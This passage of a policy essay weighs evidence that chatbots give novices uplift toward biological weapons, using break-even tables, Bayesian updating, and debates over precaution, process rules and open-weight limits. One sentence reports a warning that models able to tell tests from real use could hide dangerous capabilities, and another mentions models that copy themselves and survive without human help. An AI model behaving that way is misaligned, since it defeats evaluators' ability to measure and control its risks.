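OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, though most respondents had not expected this until after 2030. This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%, because people who thought the test was very hard may have assumed that any system able to pass it would also be good at guiding a novice through laboratory work. Active Site's trial that summer found little evidence of that ability.

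The two sets of estimates also overlap, so an official should not count them as independent sources. Righetti, who used forecasting data in his own report, helped to write the survey, as did Emily Soice, the first author on the MIT paper.

A third estimate, from the blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, puts the expected harm from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs at around 100,000 deaths a year, or $100 billion to $1 trillion. The post bases this mainly on an added yearly chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%" of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed about 30 million people. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, so reaching 100,000 requires a higher chance or a deadlier pandemic.

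The next table shows how high *p* would have to be under each estimate. "Never" means the measure would cost more than it saved even if the warning were certain.

| Estimate | *L* per year | $50 million measure, *r* = 10% | $20 billion measure, *r* = 10% | $20 billion measure, *r* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed figures | $10 billion | 5% | Never | Never |
| Williams and colleagues, at 100,000 deaths per epidemic | $10.5 billion | 4.8% | Never | Never |
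| Righetti's reviewers | $52.5 billion | 1% | Never | 42% |
| Righetti | $100 billion | 0.5% | Never | 22% |
| *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.05% to 0.5% | Never if *L* is below $200 billion, 20% if it is $1 trillion | 2% to 22% |

The $50 million measure passes in every row if *p* is just above 5%, so officials don't need to settle the argument about *L* before adopting it. Whether the $20 billion measure passes depends almost entirely on which estimate they believe and how well they think the measure would work.

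The 90% in the last column has some basis in the survey. Experts estimated the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, and at 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. The safeguards would therefore remove about 90% of the risk added by AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But they combined closed weights, protection against attempts to get round a model's refusals, and compulsory DNA screening in major economies, so the forecast doesn't show that closing the weights alone would prevent 90% of the added loss.

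### How far evidence should move an official

An official who starts with a 10% estimate that chatbots give real uplift (another assumption) can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each kind of evidence should change it. An alarming demonstration might be 95% likely if uplift is real and 80% likely if it isn't. Her new estimate would then be (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 12%.

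| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if uplift is real | Chance if it is not | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming demonstration | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Positive trial, 80% power | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Null result, 80% power | 20% | 95% | 2% |
| Positive trial, 20% power | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Null result, 20% power | 80% | 95% | 9% |

About 16 independent demonstrations would shift her view as much as one positive result from a trial with 80% power. There were fewer than 16 demonstrations in 2023, and some involved the same people.

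With the assumed saving of $1 billion, a 10% chance already justifies any measure that costs less than $100 million a year. The demonstration raises this limit to about $117 million. It should therefore change her decision only about measures that cost between those two amounts, because cheaper ones were already worth adopting and more expensive ones still are not.

The last row matters for anyone who cites the later studies as a refutation, because a null result from a trial with 20% power should barely reassure officials. Officials who fear next year's models need a separate estimate of the risk from those models. Even a strong null result should lower that estimate less than it lowers the estimate for the models tested.

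### Precaution or proof

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An earlier edition, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, also said that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible. The 2026 report's writing group included Elizabeth Seger, who had led the GovAI paper on restricting open models, and Sayash Kapoor, who had asked for evidence of marginal risk. The report makes no policy recommendations, so people who agree that the dilemma exists can still disagree about what to do.

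One answer is precaution, the principle that officials should guard against severe or irreversible harm without waiting for proof. The history of tobacco is an argument for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The paper also notes that a record without accidents can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

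Precautionary restrictions have dangers too. Limiting AI models could delay a vaccine or a better way to detect outbreaks, and the precautionary principle does not help officials decide which loss to fear more. It also gives too much influence to whoever describes the worst catastrophe. If the assumed loss rises from $10 trillion to $10 quadrillion, the $20 billion measure passes once *p* exceeds 2%, even though the evidence about chatbots has not changed.

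The opposite standard is to demand proof of marginal risk. Peppin and colleagues described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative or limited in method, so under a strict version of this standard, officials would wait for better ones. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. This approach would keep them from restricting AI to suppress information that any library holds. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more moderate position in a 2024 article, reserving the high standard for "highly committal policy".

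Demanding strict proof means, in practice, treating an unmeasured risk as if it were zero. That is especially unsatisfactory when the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that developers disclose selectively and that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. Unless controlled studies are required, a developer may do better under this standard by not running one.

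Casper and colleagues print three quotations asking for more evidence, from debates about tobacco, climate change and AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. The resemblance shows that an industry can abuse a call for evidence, but not that such a call is always wrong. By 1965, the year of the tobacco quotation, the US Surgeon General had already published a report linking smoking to lung cancer, whereas in October 2023 no published controlled study had tested whether chatbots help people make biological weapons.

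### Tying measures to test results

Officials can also agree in advance that a particular test result will trigger a particular measure. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does. Governments already use such rules in disaster planning.

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a low standard of evidence, but a reasonable one for a safeguard that imposes little burden and is easy to remove.

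More expensive measures need a stricter trigger, and Righetti's ten-point increase is a good candidate because he specified the trial in advance. Detecting a rise from 1% to 11% with 80% power would take about 90 people in each group, only slightly more than Active Site had. By a standard calculation, Active Site's main result is compatible with chatbots having changed novices' completion rate by anything from a ten-point drop to a seven-point rise, which is evidence against a ten-point gain from the models of mid-2025. The two trials aren't fully comparable, since Righetti's would use science graduates, last three months and cover the whole process.

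Testing a model by itself is cheaper than testing people who use it, but the results are a less reliable trigger for policy. The data company Scale AI reported that the best model working alone often outperformed non-experts using models, so a model's own score can overstate what its users would achieve. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can also understate risk, because dangerous capabilities could go undetected in models that distinguish tests from real use.

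Most of these commitments are also voluntary, so a company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* says a weaker commitment would be acceptable if the company made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides, but that this is unlikely. A legislature could reduce the problem by writing the trigger into law and having someone other than the developer run the test.

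### Paying for information first

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but say "the exact opposite" is true of process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

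They propose 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute to study AI. They also want developers to document dangers, because lawyers commonly advise companies against doing so.

Officials can estimate whether a trial is worth funding. Suppose a measure costs $300 million a year and would save $1 billion a year if the warning were true. At a *p* of 10%, it would save only $100 million a year on average, so officials should not adopt it yet. A trial with 80% power has a 12.5% chance of a positive result, which would raise *p* to 64% and the expected saving to $640 million, for a net gain of $340 million a year. Multiplying that gain by the 12.5% chance makes the trial worth about $42 million a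 year. Jasper Götting estimated that an adequate trial would cost millions, so it would probably pay for itself quickly.

On the same figures, officials should adopt a $50 million measure immediately, because waiting a year would forgo an expected net gain of $50 million. They should still commission the trial. A null result would cut the expected saving to about $23 million a year, less than the measure's cost, and they should then repeal it. Writing a review date into the original rule would make repeal easier.

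One objection is that information about AI goes out of date quickly. A trial can take a year to plan, run and publish, and by then people are using better models. Officials would therefore need repeated trials, with cheaper tests in between.

Another objection is that process rules may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if officials go further after seeing the evidence, they will be doing so because of the evidence, which is how policy should work. That is a good answer if officials respond to reassuring results as readily as to alarming ones. Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside AI's possible harms to society. That burden should be compared only with the harms the paperwork would prevent, which may also be small.

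### Evidence for each of the 2023 measures

Officials should demand more evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to undo. By that standard, the demonstrations were enough to justify some parts of the October 2023 order and irrelevant to others.

| Measure | Evidence officials should demand | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies by Homeland Security and the National Academies | A plausible way for AI to cause harm | Met, though the studies should have compared people with and without AI |
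| Reporting of red-teaming results | Signs that models have relevant knowledge | Met by Anthropic's work |
| Reporting of models above the general computing threshold | The same, plus a rough link between computing power and capability | Met, if the government reviewed the threshold regularly |
| Lower threshold for biological models | Some evidence about biological design tools | Not met by the demonstrations |
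| DNA screening as a condition of federal funding | Evidence that suppliers fill dangerous orders, and that screening would stop some of them | Largely met, without any evidence about AI |
| Limits on open-weight models (not in the order) | Controlled evidence of uplift beyond search engines and closed models, and estimates of what the limits would prevent and cost | Not met |

The lower threshold for biological models is the hardest of the order's provisions to justify. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules, arguing that a badly set one only makes some companies file extra paperwork. The threshold was therefore a tolerable guess for a process rule, but it would not have been for a ban on releasing models.

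The break-even rule needs a small change for screening, because screening can also stop attackers who never use a chatbot. Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year amounts to a loss of $17.5 billion at his value per life. A screening rule that cost $50 million a year would have to prevent only about 0.3% of that loss to pay for itself, even if AI added nothing to the risk. At the low end of his reviewers' range, 100 deaths a year, it would have to prevent nearly 6%. The order's version might not have achieved that, because it did not cover attackers without a federal grant. A rule covering every customer would have a better chance.

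The case for limits on open weights is much harder to make. If a positive trial had raised *p* to 64%, a limit that prevented 90% of Righetti's $100 billion would save about $58 billion a year. With the assumed *L* of $10 billion, it would save less than $6 billion. Officials would need to narrow that gap and estimate what outside researchers and businesses would lose. They would also need to judge how much a national limit could prevent if developers abroad released similar models.

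*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* shows how much the answer can depend on other beliefs. Despite its estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, the post argues that people most worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against such releases, because open models help outside researchers make AI safer and help the public understand it, which may prevent a larger catastrophe. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with small ones. If so, developers could withhold only the largest models and keep most of the benefit.

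Other measures could also reduce the risk. The post offers a guess that filtering virology out of an open model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and suggests that much better DNA screening could remove most of it until AI can help design new weapons. Officials should try such measures before general limits on release, because they cost less and are easier to reverse.

### What advocates owe their audience

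*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people cite in public comments on US AI policy, borrows a distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers from research on science advice. Issue advocates support a policy and present evidence that narrows the choice towards it, while honest brokers widen the choice by presenting a range of views and findings. Both roles are legitimate, and it would be unreasonable to expect Esvelt or Amodei to argue as if they had no opinion. But officials rarely have time to check a warning themselves, so advocates should make its limits easy to see.

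Papers and testimony should mention a missing control group in the same place as the claim it weakens. A senator's aide with five minutes to read the MIT paper will see the forecast in its abstract and miss the caveats in its methods section. "Nobody has yet compared this with a search engine" is short enough to fit into any abstract or opening statement.

Claims about present and future models need separate probabilities, so that officials can adopt inexpensive measures for present risks and prepare stronger ones for future risks. Separate figures would also make it harder for a reporter to present a forecast as a discovery.

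Advocates and critics of regulation should both disclose their employers, funders, investments and any policy they already favoured. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that new rules might affect, including Meta and several AI start-ups. A later note acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Such ties don't refute the article, any more than Open Philanthropy's grants refute the case for caution, but readers need to know about them when deciding how closely to check an argument.

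Advocates should also say what would change their minds, preferably before the results arrive. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* does this fairly well. It says open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. It also says openness would be less beneficial if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. Righetti put his model online so that readers could change any assumption and see how the result changed.

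Sceptics should make the same commitment. Someone who thinks chatbots add nothing to a search engine could agree to support stricter rules if an independent trial found Righetti's ten-point gain. Someone who wants limits on open weights could agree to drop that demand for a given generation of models if a trial of that size found no such gain.
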